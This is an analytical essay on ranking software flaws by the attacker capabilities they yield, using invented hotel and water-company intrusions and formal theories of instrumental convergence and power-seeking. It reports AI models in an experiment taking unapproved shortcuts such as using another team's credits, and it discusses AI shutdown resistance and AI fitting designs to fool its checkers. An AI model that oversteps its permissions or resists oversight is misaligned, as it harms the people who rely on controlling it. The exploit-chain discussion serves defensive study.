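# Ranking attack capabilities without knowing the attacker's goal

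## What attackers gain from a flaw, and the case for ranking without goals

Goal-agnostic ranking is a way to decide which weaknesses in computer systems to repair first. Defenders rank weaknesses by what each would let an attacker do, regardless of what any particular attacker wants. The rationale is that a few capabilities, such as running one's own code on a machine or holding its passwords, help with almost any attack. Software companies and, more recently, researchers who test AI systems for hacking ability already use similar rankings.

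NIST's *vulnerability*, an entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives more than a dozen definitions of the field's basic term. Several describe a weakness that some "threat source" could exploit or trigger. One instead describes a flaw that could lead to a failure of confidentiality, integrity or availability, the classic losses in computer security. The US federal standard FIPS 199, reproduced in Clayton State University's *fips 199*, defines a loss of confidentiality as the unauthorized disclosure of information, a loss of integrity as its unauthorized modification or destruction, and a loss of availability as the disruption of access to it or of its use.

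Ben Hawkes, in Isosceles' *Exploit Equivalence Classes*, defines a bug as a mismatch between what a programmer intended and what the programmer wrote. Attackers care about the attack primitive a bug provides, which is a reusable ability such as writing any value to any memory address. They can often turn a weak primitive into a stronger one, or combine the primitives of two bugs to gain an ability neither bug provides alone. Hawkes defines an exploit as a collection of primitives combined to make the system do something it should not.

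How much an exploit achieves depends on where its code runs. An administrator's programs have many more permissions than an ordinary user's. Both run on top of the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files and hardware. A sandbox isolates a program from code and data outside the sandbox. In its published criteria for repairing Windows, Microsoft calls such a separation a security boundary when it divides areas with different levels of trust. The separation between an ordinary program and the kernel qualifies, but the one between an administrator and the kernel does not, because an administrator can already switch the protections off.

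### An invented intrusion

Suppose Harbour Hotels runs a booking website where guests upload a photo of their passport. The program that resizes the photos reads each photo's dimensions from the file and sets aside memory to match, but it never checks that the photo fits in that memory.

An attacker uploads an image file whose contents are longer than its stated size, and the excess overwrites neighbouring memory. The attacker now has a primitive, the ability to write just past the end of one block of memory. It is little use alone, because the operating system loads programs at unpredictable addresses (a protection called address-space layout randomization) and the attacker cannot tell where anything is. But a second bug adds a few stray bytes to the resized image that the attacker gets back, and those bytes contain an address. With this second primitive, the attacker can aim the write,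 redirect the program and make it run instructions of the attacker's choice, which is called code execution.

The resizing program runs in a sandbox under an account with few rights, so at first the attacker can read other guests' uploads and little else. The attacker then uses an unpatched flaw in the server's kernel to gain administrator rights, which is called privilege escalation, and can now open a configuration file that holds the password to the guest database. The password is key material, a secret that proves identity or unlocks data. Before using it, the attacker establishes persistence by adding a login key to the server's list of accepted keys, which preserves access after a restart or even after the picture bug is fixed. Over the next three weeks, the attacker copies out the database in small pieces, and Harbour Hotels loses the confidentiality of its guests' records.

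A different attacker could have taken the same steps up to the last one. An extortion gang would have encrypted the database, causing a loss of availability, and demanded money to restore it. A fraudster would have altered the refunds, causing a loss of integrity. *ExploitGym* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can turn known flaws into working attacks, also describes exploitation as starting with a small flaw, moving to stronger primitives and privileges, and causing a concrete harm only at the end.

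### The argument in four premises

Defenders usually start with a threat model, a statement of which attackers, abilities and losses a defence has to deal with. NIST's *threat modeling* describes the activity as a form of risk assessment that covers both the attack and defence sides. Goal-agnostic ranking leaves out the attacker's aims, which are part of the attack side.

1. Attackers with different final aims share intermediate needs.
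2. A short list of capabilities meets those needs: code execution, privilege escalation, key material and persistence.
3. Technical facts alone can put these capabilities in order.
4. That order approximates what the capabilities are worth to actual attackers.

Therefore a defender can rank weaknesses by the capabilities they yield, without modelling anyone's goals.

Premise 1 is a security version of what AI-safety writers call instrumental convergence, and it has decent evidence behind it. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reviews the 90 zero-days that Google tracked in 2025, defining a zero-day as a vulnerability that attackers exploited before a patch was publicly available. Different kinds of attackers used them, mainly to run code on remote machines, and after that to gain privileges. Companies that sell surveillance tools accounted for more of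 the attributed cases than traditional state espionage groups did, and financially motivated groups accounted for nine. In July 2025 a financially motivated group was spreading malware through the vulnerability CVE-2025-8088, and in the same period so was a cluster that Google suspects of overlapping with a Russian group known for both espionage and theft.

These figures are biased towards the premise. A count of exploited software flaws leaves out attackers who log in with bought passwords and employees who falsify records, and it covers only exploits that somebody detected and disclosed. It shows that people who break in through new software flaws want similar things first, but not that attackers in general do.

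ATT&CK, a catalogue of intruders' behaviour maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, is evidence for premise 2. It groups intruders' actions by "tactic", the reason for an action. The tactics include execution, persistence, privilege escalation and credential access, so the short list matches things that intruders demonstrably try to get. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) dates the current version to October 2026. It is less clear whether the list is long enough, because the tactics also include reconnaissance, the gathering of information for planning later operations. An attacker who has administrator rights may still need to find out which of 400 tables holds the payroll, and those rights do not provide that information by themselves.

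*A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata and Wing, 2011) is the clearest precedent for premise 3. Manadhata and Wing measured the ways into a piece of software, giving each a damage potential and an effort. For a method (a callable piece of the program), the damage potential depends on the privilege it runs with, so a method running as root, the administrator account on Linux, has a higher damage potential than one that does not. The effort depends on the access rights an attacker needs before calling the method. They included technical impact, such as a gain in privilege, but left out business impact, such as lost money. They also made no assumptions about the attacker's skill or resources.

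Under Manadhata and Wing's rule, one resource contributes more to the attack surface than another if it has higher damage potential and requires less effort, or if it is better for the attacker on one of these and equal on the other. This settles many comparisons, but not those where one resource is both more damaging and harder to reach. For those, Manadhata and Wing divide damage potential by effort, which requires numerical values for both.

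Suppose method A runs as root but only administrators can call it, while method B runs as an ordinary user and anyone can call it. Each method's score is its privilege value divided by its effort value. If root privilege has a value of 4 and user privilege 2, and administrator access has an effort of 4 and open access 1, then A scores 4/4 = 1 and B scores 2/1 = 2, so B ranks first. If the value of root privilege rises to 12, A scores 3 and ranks first, even though root has a higher value than user in both cases. Manadhata and Wing concede that the exact values are subjective and that nobody can automate the choice. Technical facts therefore give only a partial order, and someone has to use judgement to complete it.

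The facts behind a ranking also change. Hawkes gives the example of two primitives common in attacks on V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. One reveals the address of an object and the other forges an object at a chosen address. Together they used to let an attacker read and write anywhere in memory, so a bug that gave both was exploitable without further argument. Hawkes expected a new sandbox inside V8 to lower their rank, since an attacker would then need another bug to escape it. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), which tested AI agents against V8 with the sandbox switched on, does rank both primitives a tier below reading and writing the whole of the program's memory. This seems to support premise 3, since the rank changed because the software changed, and revising it required no knowledge of attackers' goals.

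Premise 4 is the weakest part of the argument. Even if the other three are true, the ranking would mislead if real attackers got most of their results from capabilities near the bottom. Manadhata and Wing more or less assume premise 4, writing that attackers are likelier to use a method with root privilege than one without. Earlier work they built on gives it some support. Michael Howard of Microsoft, with Jon Pincus and Wing, scored seven versions of Windows by weighting the features that attacks tend to use, and the scores agreed with how badly the versions had suffered from worms such as Code Red and Nimda. But they had picked the features from the history of attacks on Windows, so the scores were bound to match that history to some extent. Pendleton, Garcia-Lebron and Xu (2016) warn in *A Survey on Security Metrics* that removing software shrinks the attack surface, but the system may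 be no safer if the software was a security tool. They considered measuring security an open problem.

### Who would want such a ranking

Some defenders cannot know who their attackers will be. The maker of an operating system, for example, sells it to banks, schools, ministries and dissidents, who have different enemies. When a flaw in Windows is reported, Microsoft asks whether it violates the purpose of a security boundary or feature and whether it is severe enough to warrant an update. Neither question concerns who might use the flaw or why. For measuring password strength, Pendleton and colleagues advise a defender who is unsure of the threat model to consider several cracking strategies, and suggest looking at the worst case or the average. A defender could similarly rank each flaw under a dozen imagined attackers with different goals. This would be more faithful to the problem, but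 it would take much more work and still require someone to imagine the attackers.

Automated bug-finders have a different reason to rank capabilities without goals. A program that searches for flaws, or an AI system that learns to, needs a signal that a machine can check thousands of times without a human judge. A machine can check whether an exploit reads forbidden memory, but not whether a competitor would pay for a guest list. Three works use checks of this kind, none of which depends on the attacker's purpose. Lee and Brumley test for forbidden reads by placing a random secret in memory outside the sandbox and requiring the exploit to return it. They split exploitation into 16 such capabilities, in five tiers ordered by impact. *ExploitGym* hides a secret that an agent can reach only through unauthorized code execution. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026), which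 covers the Linux and Windows kernels, distinguishes general instability from a precise primitive, such as a leaked kernel address or a write to a chosen location.

The third interested group is smaller and more speculative. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a proposal called STEM AI, in which developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They would inspect its internal workings to make sure that it was not reasoning about anything else. The aim is a powerful problem-solver that has no model of human beings and is therefore much less able to deceive them.

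Hubinger refers readers to Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant's *Thoughts on Human Models* for the fuller case. Their main example is an AI that designs a city's transit system, which people check by looking at the design. If the AI has learned what people approve of, the design may look good because the AI fitted it to the checkers. Looking good is better evidence that the design is good if the AI knows only about transit, because the check is then more independent of the design. They add that a system that models people accurately is already close to one that manipulates them.

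Hubinger acknowledges weaknesses in STEM AI. A model that considers only technical problems might still build models that consider other things. In the limit, the best such systems would probably still acquire intermediate goals that conflict with people's interests, so the proposal depends on preventing this during training. A system that is not allowed to think about people also cannot help with research on making AI safe for them.

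Hubinger's examples of work for a system that doesn't reason about people are protein folding and nanotechnology. Finding software flaws could also belong on that list, since programs are formal objects and a crash is the same whoever causes it, but only if the system can tell important flaws from trivial ones without reasoning about attackers, who are people. Goal-agnostic ranking would let it do that. However, Kumar and Garrabrant raise a difficulty that applies here too, which is that even abstract puzzles carry some information about whoever designed them. Similarly, a ranking whose weights come from the history of attacks carries information about attackers, even if the word "attacker" never appears in the system's data.

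### Where the ranking should fail

The argument looks doubtful from the outset for sabotage, the theft of particular data, and integrity attacks. An attacker with administrator rights could carry out any of these at Harbour Hotels, so the capabilities at the top of the ranking are sufficient for the harm, but they may not be necessary.

A saboteur wants to stop a booking system on the busiest weekend of the year. A flaw that lets anyone freeze the server with one malformed request is enough, even though it gives the saboteur no code execution, privileges, keys or foothold.

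An attacker who wants one journalist's travel dates needs a single record. If a logged-in guest can see another guest's booking by changing a number in the web address, the attacker can find that record in a minute but gains nothing that would help against any other target.

An integrity attack aims to make data, results or decisions wrong while the system appears to work. The federal definition of a loss of integrity is wider, since it includes destruction. Suppose the refund form accepts whatever amount the guest's browser sends. An attacker could use this flaw to submit one false amount at a time, so a ranking by capability would put it well below the picture bug, even if no attacker ever found a way out of the picture program's sandbox.

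## Three meanings of "valuable whatever the goal"

Premise 4 of the argument for goal-agnostic ranking was that a technical order of capabilities approximates what they are worth to attackers. But attackers with different aims value the same capability differently, so the claim that one capability is worth more than another "whatever the goal" could mean several things:

- Dominance: whoever holds the capability can do everything the other one allows, so it is at least as good for every goal.
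- Average value: the capability is better on average over some mixture of goals, though some attackers would prefer the other.
- Worst-case value: the attacker who gains most from the capability gains more than any attacker could gain from the other. (It is the worst case for the defender.)

AI-safety researchers have met the same ambiguity in debating instrumental convergence, the thesis that a few intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless someone explicitly counteracts these tendencies. In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its usual form, which is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things because these would raise their chances of success for a wide range of final goals and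 situations. His examples include survival, better technology and resources, and later writers added power. An intruder's persistence and privileges closely resemble survival and power, and much of the mathematics that philosophers and computer scientists have used to test the thesis also applies to intruders.

### Six aims and three capabilities

Suppose a water company keeps its accounts on a server and runs its pumps with controllers, small industrial computers on a separate network. Each of its attackers has one of six aims. The company knows of three flaws. One lets an attacker run code on the server as an ordinary user, another gives the attacker administrator control of the server, and the third lets an attacker write commands to a pump controller. The sealed file in the table is encrypted, and its key is kept elsewhere.

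| Aim | User-level code execution | Administrator control | Controller-write flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the server's computing power | yes | yes | no |
| Stop the service | yes | yes | no |
| Read the customer database | no | yes | no |
| Alter the ledger | no | yes | no |
| Read the sealed file | no | no | no |
| Trip a physical controller | no | no | yes |

A capability's average value is the sum of the weights of the aims it makes possible, where each aim's weight is the share of attackers who have it. With equal weights, user-level execution scores 2/6, administrator control 4/6 and the controller flaw 1/6.

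If half of the attackers want to trip the controller and the rest are spread evenly over the other five aims, each of those five has a weight of 0.1. User-level execution then scores 0.20, administrator control 0.40 and the controller flaw 0.50. The controller flaw has moved from last place to first, although the software has not changed. If the other aims keep equal shares, the controller flaw overtakes user-level execution once more than 2/7 of attackers want to trip the controller, and administrator control once more than 4/9 do.

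No weighting puts user-level execution above administrator control. The difference between their scores is the weight of reading the database plus the weight of altering the ledger, and weights cannot be negative. The two tie only if both weights are zero, meaning nobody wants the database or the ledger. More generally, a capability that dominates another scores at least as high under every weighting. Conversely, a capability that scores at least as high under every weighting must be at least as good for each aim separately, because some weightings put all the weight on a single aim.

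The worst case gives no order at all in this table, because each capability fully achieves some aim and so all three score 1. To separate them, the company would have to estimate what success is worth to each attacker. Say that computing power is worth $1,000, stopping the service $20,000, the database $50,000, the ledger $80,000 and the controller $2 million. The worst-case values are then $20,000 for user-level execution, $80,000 for administrator control and $2 million for the controller flaw. (Theorists who measure leaks of secrets take a similar maximum over "gain functions" and call it a capacity.)

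A worst-case ranking can be made without knowing how common each aim is. But it requires assigning a value to every aim, and the result can depend entirely on one of them. If the company had left the controller off its list, the controller flaw would have scored zero.

### POWER, an average over goals

The best-known formal measure of value over many goals comes from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They place an agent in a Markov decision process, which is a set of states together with rules for how the agent's actions move it between them. A goal is a reward function, which assigns each state a number for how good it is to be there. Their measure is

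POWER(s) = ((1−γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

- s is the agent's current state. For an intruder, this would be the accounts, keys and machines under the intruder's control.
- R is a reward function, and R(s) is the reward for being in state s.
- γ (gamma) is the discount rate, a number between 0 and 1. A reward t steps ahead counts for γ to the power t of its full amount, so with γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps ahead counts for about a third.
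- V*(s) is the largest discounted total of rewards that the agent can collect from s onwards, if it plans perfectly for R.
- E is the average over all the reward functions in some probability distribution.

Turner and colleagues subtract R(s) because the agent receives it for already being in s, which it can't control. The factor (1−γ)/γ keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

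Suppose the reward of each state is a random number between 0 and 1. If an agent is in a dead end, a state it can never leave, with reward r, staying there forever gives a total of r/(1−γ). Subtracting the initial r leaves rγ/(1−γ), and multiplying by (1−γ)/γ gives back r, which averages 1/2, so the dead end has a POWER of 1/2. If the agent can instead either stay put or move to one other state and stay there, it will choose whichever has the higher reward. The higher of two random numbers between 0 and 1 averages 2/3, so the second option raises POWER from 1/2 to 2/3, even though the calculation doesn't specify the agent's goal.

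But POWER still depends on the distribution of goals, as the weighted scores for the water company do. Those scores are a simple version of POWER, with one step, no discounting and one aim per attacker. Turner and colleagues point out that if the only goal in the distribution is to reach the shutdown state, that state has the maximum POWER.

Their solution is to compare states over all the ways of shuffling a distribution, so that different states get the rewards. One state has more POWER "for most" distributions if, whichever distribution one starts from, at least as many of its shuffled versions favour that state as favour the other. Turner and colleagues proved that this is so whenever the state's options include a relabelled copy of the other's. (They ignore options in the other state that no goal would make uniquely best.)

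The weights of the water company's attackers can be shuffled in the same way. One aim has a weight of 0.5 and the other five have 0.1 each, so there are six versions, one for each aim that could get the 0.5. Administrator control scores higher than the controller flaw in five of them, by 0.8 to 0.1 if the most common aim is one of the four it makes possible and by 0.4 to 0.1 if it is the sealed file. It scores lower only when the most common aim is the controller. A water company whose attackers mostly want to reach the pumps is in that sixth version, so the results from the other five don't apply to it. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that counting shuffles gives each one equal weight, though some may be more likely in practice.

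Two of their appendices also apply to intruders. In one, they show that a position with more POWER is not always the better choice for most goals. In their counterexample, one position has a POWER of 3/4 and another has 2/3, but moving to the weaker one is optimal with probability 2/3 because the stronger one is a detour for most goals. Administrator rights can also be a detour. The attacker who could read a journalist's booking at Harbour Hotels by changing a number in the web address had no reason to take over the server first.

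The other appendix concerns agents who cannot find the best plan. Someone choosing a lottery ticket could in principle choose the winning one, but it would be odd to say they have the power to win. Turner and colleagues therefore define a version of POWER that replaces the best possible plan with the best plan the agent knows. Under this definition, the value of a capability depends on the attacker's knowledge as well as the attacker's goal, so administrator control of a server is worth less to an intruder who does not know where to find the payroll.

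### How much follows from ignorance of goals

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) asks how much we can predict about an agent when we know almost nothing about its goals. Tarsney imagines a "random agent", which rates every final outcome between 0 and 1 and maximizes its expected rating. Tarsney assumes that any shuffling of the ratings among the outcomes is equally likely, that no pattern of ratings is ruled out in advance, and that the agent is not indifferent between all outcomes. The agent then chooses between two positions, each of which gives it a set of lotteries (probability distributions over the outcomes) to choose from.

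Tarsney grades convergence by how reliably the agent chooses the higher-ranked position. A ranking is weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked position as the other, strictly convergent if it is more likely to, and absolutely convergent if it does so with probability 1. This has to hold however the ratings arise, within the three conditions. Tarsney considers four ways in which position A could be more powerful than position B:

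| Relation | Meaning | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | A allows everything B allows, and more | strict |
| Interiority | A extends what B allows in every direction | absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | A allows everything B allows, and more, once the outcomes are relabelled | weak |
| Permuted interiority | A extends what B allows in every direction, once the outcomes are relabelled | strict |

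Inclusion is the same as dominance. It does not guarantee absolute convergence, because an agent may have no use for the extra options. At the water company, only attackers who want the database or the ledger gain from having administrator control instead of user-level execution. Attackers with any of the other four aims do equally well with either. If all six aims are equally common and indifferent attackers toss a coin, attackers choose administrator control two thirds of the time (2/6 plus half of 4/6).

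The ties matter once gaining the extra options has a downside. Suppose an intruder with user-level execution can try a kernel exploit that sometimes crashes the server and alerts the defenders. An intruder who wants the database may well accept the risk, but one who only wants computing power should not accept any risk, since administrator control adds nothing for that intruder. Tarsney argues more generally that under interiority, any random agent will run a small enough risk to reach the stronger position, whereas under inclusion it might not. An all-purpose resource such as money comes closest to interiority, but Tarsney admits that even this case involves a good deal of idealization.

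Tarsney also shows that gathering information fits the scheme. If learning something has no downside, an agent can always ignore what it learned and act as it would have done anyway, so the information never shrinks the set of available lotteries. This is a reason to add reconnaissance to the short list of capabilities in premise 2, although an intruder doing reconnaissance usually risks being noticed.

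The most important result for a ranking of flaws is negative. Tarsney proved that no complete ranking of positions can be convergent, even if one asks only that the higher-ranked position be at least as likely a choice, and a more likely one where it ranks strictly higher. With six outcomes, the proof compares these two positions:

- In the "veto" position, the agent removes one outcome of its choice, and the other five have a probability of 1/5 each.
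- In the "boost" position, the agent raises one outcome of its choice to 3/8, and the other five have a probability of 1/8 each.

Tarsney calls an agent "hard to please" if it likes only one outcome. Such an agent prefers the boost, which gives it that outcome with probability 3/8, compared with 1/5 from the veto. An agent is "easy to please" if it dislikes only one outcome. It prefers the veto, which lets it avoid that outcome entirely, whereas the boost leaves a 1/8 chance of it. The three conditions don't determine which type of agent is more common, so they don't determine which position is more powerful.

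Attackers also differ in how hard they are to please. A spy who needs one particular document is hard to please, and values a flaw that improves the odds of reaching a chosen target more than one that lets the attacker erase the traces of an attack. An extortionist who will take any valuable victim and only wants to avoid arrest is easy to please, and may have the opposite preference.

Tarsney thinks that convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome, because nothing can be better than that for any goal. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive. An intruder who controlled every machine, account and backup in a company would have nearly absolute power there. But a single flaw rarely gives an attacker that much control, and a defender would hardly need a theory to rank such a flaw first.

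### Useful to have and worth pursuing

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects that Bostrom's statement conflates the claim that certain things would be valuable to have with the claim that it would be rational to pursue them. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many ends, but Gallow won't try to become one because the attempt would take too much time and probably fail. Gallow adds that the claim about value is easily made trivial. If "power" means an ability to get what one wants with no drawbacks, then it is useful by definition, but birthday candles with no drawbacks are useful in that sense too. Even having more options can be a disadvantage, because choosing takes longer and the extra options may provoke rivals.

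Gallow then considers agents with randomly selected desires. For any two one-off acts, such desires are just as likely to favour one as the other. This is consistent with Tarsney, because a one-off act has fixed consequences, while Tarsney's positions leave the agent further choices. For decisions in several stages, Gallow finds a bias towards acts that allow more choices later. Gallow also finds biases towards leaving less to chance and towards keeping one's present desires, but none towards survival or resources as such. Capabilities are valuable because of the later choices they allow, so the bias towards more choices is the one that supports ranking them. Gallow considers these biases weak evidence for the catastrophic conclusions that others have drawn from the thesis. *The Veto Variable (2026)* still builds on a goal-independent set of intermediate goals, but acknowledges that Gallow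 found biases, not guarantees.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, divides the thesis into three claims of increasing strength. Goal Realization is the claim that some things would help with a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of agents are likely to pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the claim that they are likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would be permanently disempowered. Thorstad would find money useful but would not rob a bank even with a guarantee of getting away with it, because Thorstad also cares about other people and the law. The argument that AI systems will take over needs Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, and Thorstad argues that the theorems of Turner and colleagues do not establish it. There are three objections:

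- The theorems mainly support the claim that agents would resist being shut down. That matters if an agent is already seeking to disempower humanity, but it does not show that agents will seek this.
- The results depend on how one counts states. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most goals favour entering it. Either agents really would go there, which makes the danger easy to fix, or the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do.
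- Shuffled goals say little about real ones. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers produces someone who would rob her, but this does not make Thorstad likely to have been that person. Adding blackmail and murder to the list multiplies the shuffles that favour crime without making crime any likelier.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem (2026)* argues similarly that getting from instrumental convergence to catastrophic resistance to shutdown takes substantial additional assumptions.

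*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) provides some experimental evidence on the difference between what is useful to an AI model and what it pursues. The study tested ten models on seven office-like computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, a model could cover a budget shortfall by taking another team's credits without the required approval. The models took such shortcuts in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two models accounted for about two thirds of the cases. When the experimenters blocked the official procedure, so that only the shortcut would work, the rate rose by 15.7 percentage points. Stressing that success was critical had no comparable effect. The shortcut was useful in most of the runs, but the models took it much more often when they could not succeed without it.

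### Which objections apply to human attackers

Some of these objections matter much less when the agents are human intruders. A defender does not need to establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, since a stolen customer database is bad enough. The objection that the theorems are mostly about shutdown doesn't apply either, because ranking software flaws isn't meant to prove that intruders want to take over the world. Most people share Thorstad's refusal to rob a bank, but anyone already running code on a stranger's server has set such scruples aside. Defenders also can't share Thorstad's hope that developers will train AI systems to have decent values, because they don't train their attackers.

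Gallow's point about costs applies in full, because intruders have limited time, every extra step can expose them, and many can get what they want without administrator rights. Ranking capabilities by what they make possible will therefore overpredict how often attackers go after the top ones. This matters a great deal if the ranking is meant to forecast attacks. For deciding what to repair, it is often enough to know what an attacker could do with each flaw, provided that the flaws are about equally easy to exploit and to fix.

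The Dreamland objection applies too, and I think it is the most damaging one for any ranking that counts goals.

Equal weighting depends on an unstated judgement about which aims to list separately. Suppose an engineer takes the water company's list of six aims and replaces "trip a physical controller" with five separate aims: stopping a pump, overspeeding it, opening a valve, closing a valve and silencing an alarm. There are now ten aims, and the controller flaw makes five of them possible. With equal weights, the flaw scores 0.50, administrator control 0.40 and user-level execution 0.20. These are the same scores as when half of the attackers wanted the controller, although this time the attackers have not changed.

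Thorstad's objection to shuffled goals also applies here, but defenders can answer it in a way that people who worry about future AI systems cannot. Human attackers have a history, so defenders can estimate how common each aim is instead of treating all shuffles alike. The resulting average may be a good guide to repairs, but it relies on a model of what attackers want, which goal-agnostic ranking was supposed to avoid.

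Human attackers don't perfectly maximize expected value either, though both POWER and Tarsney's proofs assume agents who do. Dominance depends less on this assumption than averages do. If administrator control allows everything that user-level execution allows, an intruder with administrator control has at least the same options, however carelessly they use them. The comparison assumes that holding the extra rights has no drawbacks. If the water company recorded only administrator sessions, an intruder who just wanted computing power might prefer the ordinary account.

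### The pairs that dominance leaves unranked

With that proviso, dominance is the only one of the three meanings that requires no information about goals. An engineer can establish it by checking whether one set of permissions contains another. Calculating average value requires a weight for each goal, and calculating worst-case value requires knowing how much each goal is worth.

However, dominance leaves many pairs unranked. Of the three pairs at the water company, it ranks only one, placing administrator control above user-level execution. The controller flaw can't be ranked against either, because it enables one aim that they don't and none that they do. Six aims can be combined into 64 different sets, including the empty set. These sets form 2,016 pairs, and one set contains the other in only 665 of them, or 33%. With ten aims, the share falls to 11%. Real capabilities can be ranked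 more often because operating systems are designed with nested permissions, but a longer and more realistic list of aims will still tend to leave more pairs unranked.

Security researchers who want a single number therefore add weights, as Manadhata and Wing had to. *Security Engineering of OpenClaw* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) orders attackers by dominance on four scales, including network reach and local access, but its overall score uses weights chosen to reflect "enterprise risk priorities".

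Even some common pairs of flaws can't be ranked. For example, one flaw might let an attacker run code as a user with few rights, while another lets an attacker read any file on the server but run nothing. The first is better for stealing computing power or stopping the service, and the second is better for copying the customer database. Neither dominates the other, so a defender who can repair only one this week has to decide which losses to worry about.

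## Code execution, privilege, keys and persistence examined one by one

Running code with few rights is hard to rank against reading every file, partly because running code may give an attacker a whole machine or only one confined program. Privilege, keys and persistence vary just as much.

### Code execution

Code execution is the ability to run instructions of one's choice on a target machine. It serves many aims because the attacker can copy, encrypt or alter files, or use the processor for something else. The attacker can choose among these after breaking in, unlike one who can only freeze a server.

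An exact description of code execution has to include the account the attacker's instructions run under, the machine they run on, and whether they run inside a sandbox. "Code execution at Harbour Hotels" could mean control of the program that resizes photos or control of the whole server.

Code execution is harder to rank when it is confined to a sandbox. Chrome displays web pages in renderers, which are sandboxed processes with very little access to the rest of the computer. Esage (2026) notes in *Chrome Exploit Mitigations* that on desktop computers each website gets its own renderer by default. An attacker who takes over the renderer of a recipe site may therefore reach only that site's content. Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, still rates code execution inside the sandbox as High, one level below Critical, in its *Severity Guidelines for Security Issues*. Much of that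 rating presumably reflects what an attacker could do with one more bug.

### Privilege escalation

Privilege escalation is a move to a set of permissions that includes all the old ones and at least one more. Moving from one hotel guest's account to another's is not escalation in this sense, because neither account includes the other's permissions. Escalation helps with many aims because an administrator can usually do whatever an ordinary user can, and can also read other users' files and switch off the logs.

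The value of extra permissions depends on what the boundary protects, so two escalations that grant the same permissions can differ in value. If a laptop's owner does all their banking, email and work in one ordinary account, an intruder in that account can already reach nearly everything the owner cares about, and administrator rights would mainly make the intruder harder to remove. On a server that a hundred companies share, an intruder who went from one company's account to administrator rights could expose the other ninety-nine.

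Escalation also requires the attacker to have some access already. An escape from the renderer's sandbox has Critical impact, but Chromium rates it High because the attacker must already control the renderer. Chromium rates a chain of bugs that leads from a web page to code execution outside the sandbox as Critical, but gives the individual bugs lower ratings. A defender who ranks flaws one at a time can therefore underrate two that an attacker could combine.

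### Key material

Key material means secrets that prove identity or unlock data, such as passwords, tokens, signing keys and encryption keys. Attackers can use it for many goals because computers generally treat whoever presents the right secret as its owner. Suppose Harbour Hotels keeps nightly copies of its guest database with a cloud provider. Anyone with the backup password can download the guest list from anywhere without exploiting a software flaw, so fixing every bug on the hotel's server would not stop them.

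The value of a key depends on its scope (what it opens) and its lifetime (how long it works). A token that opens one guest's booking for fifteen minutes is worth little to most attackers. A key that signs a company's software updates for ten years could let its holder pass off malicious code as genuine on every customer's machine. A ranking that records both simply as stolen credentials misses most of this difference. Extra safeguards also reduce a key's value, as when a login requires both a password and a code from the owner's phone.

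An encryption key without the data it unlocks is harder to rank. At the water company, neither administrator control nor any of the other capabilities could open the sealed file, because its key was elsewhere. The key is equally useless to someone who can't get the file. An attacker needs both to read the contents, so a defender can't represent their combined value by scoring each separately and adding the scores.

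### Persistence

Persistence is access that survives restarts, password changes or repairs. Few kinds survive all three. The login key the intruder added at Harbour Hotels, for example, would not survive a complete reinstallation of the server. Persistence helps with any aim that takes time, including spying, slow theft and waiting to cause damage on the busiest weekend of the year.

Persistence is valuable only when an attacker has some access to preserve. In Chromium's *Security Severity Guidelines* for ChromeOS, Google's operating system for laptops, it appears as a property of that access. A typical critical case is a chain of bugs that gives persistent root access.

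How much persistence adds depends on the attacker's pace. Suppose an intruder without the backup password copies a twentieth of the guest database each day to avoid notice. Without persistence, the intruder loses access when Harbour Hotels fixes the bug and restarts the server after a week, and has 35% of the records. With persistence, the intruder has all of them after twenty days. An intruder who copies the whole database in one night gets everything either way, and leaving a foothold behind only adds a way to be discovered.

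Persistence and key material also overlap. The backup password keeps working after restarts and repairs without the attacker modifying anything on the server, so it gives persistent access until somebody changes it.

### How one primitive becomes another

Attackers rarely gain these capabilities directly. Hawkes uses the word "boost" for turning a primitive into a stronger one, such as turning a small overwrite into the ability to read and write anywhere in memory. If attackers can do this reliably, a defender should rank the weak primitive about as high as the strong one.

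But proving that a bug allows this by writing an exploit takes time and skill, and a failed attempt proves nothing, since another person might succeed. Isosceles therefore proposes "exploit equivalence classes". A class consists of the bugs that give the same primitives on the same platform, with the same protections and settings. Once somebody has written a working exploit for one of them, a researcher who finds another can point to that exploit instead of writing a new one. Hawkes stresses that the similarity has to be very close. If the primitive or its environment differs even slightly, the old exploit may not prove anything about the new bug.

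A new defence can therefore invalidate a whole class at once. Hawkes's example was the sandbox inside V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. *The V8 Sandbox*, by the V8 team, reports that every Chrome exploit caught in real attacks from 2021 to 2023 began with memory corruption in a renderer, and that 60% of these flaws were in V8. After corrupting V8's memory, an attacker would typically look for an object that stores the address of a block of data, and change that address to make the object refer to any memory in the process.

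With the sandbox on, V8 stores a 40-bit offset from the start of a reserved region instead of a full address. A 40-bit offset can span only one terabyte, which is the size of the region, so any offset an attacker writes still points inside it. For data outside the region, V8 stores a position in a protected table of addresses. The sandbox slows typical workloads by about 1% or less.

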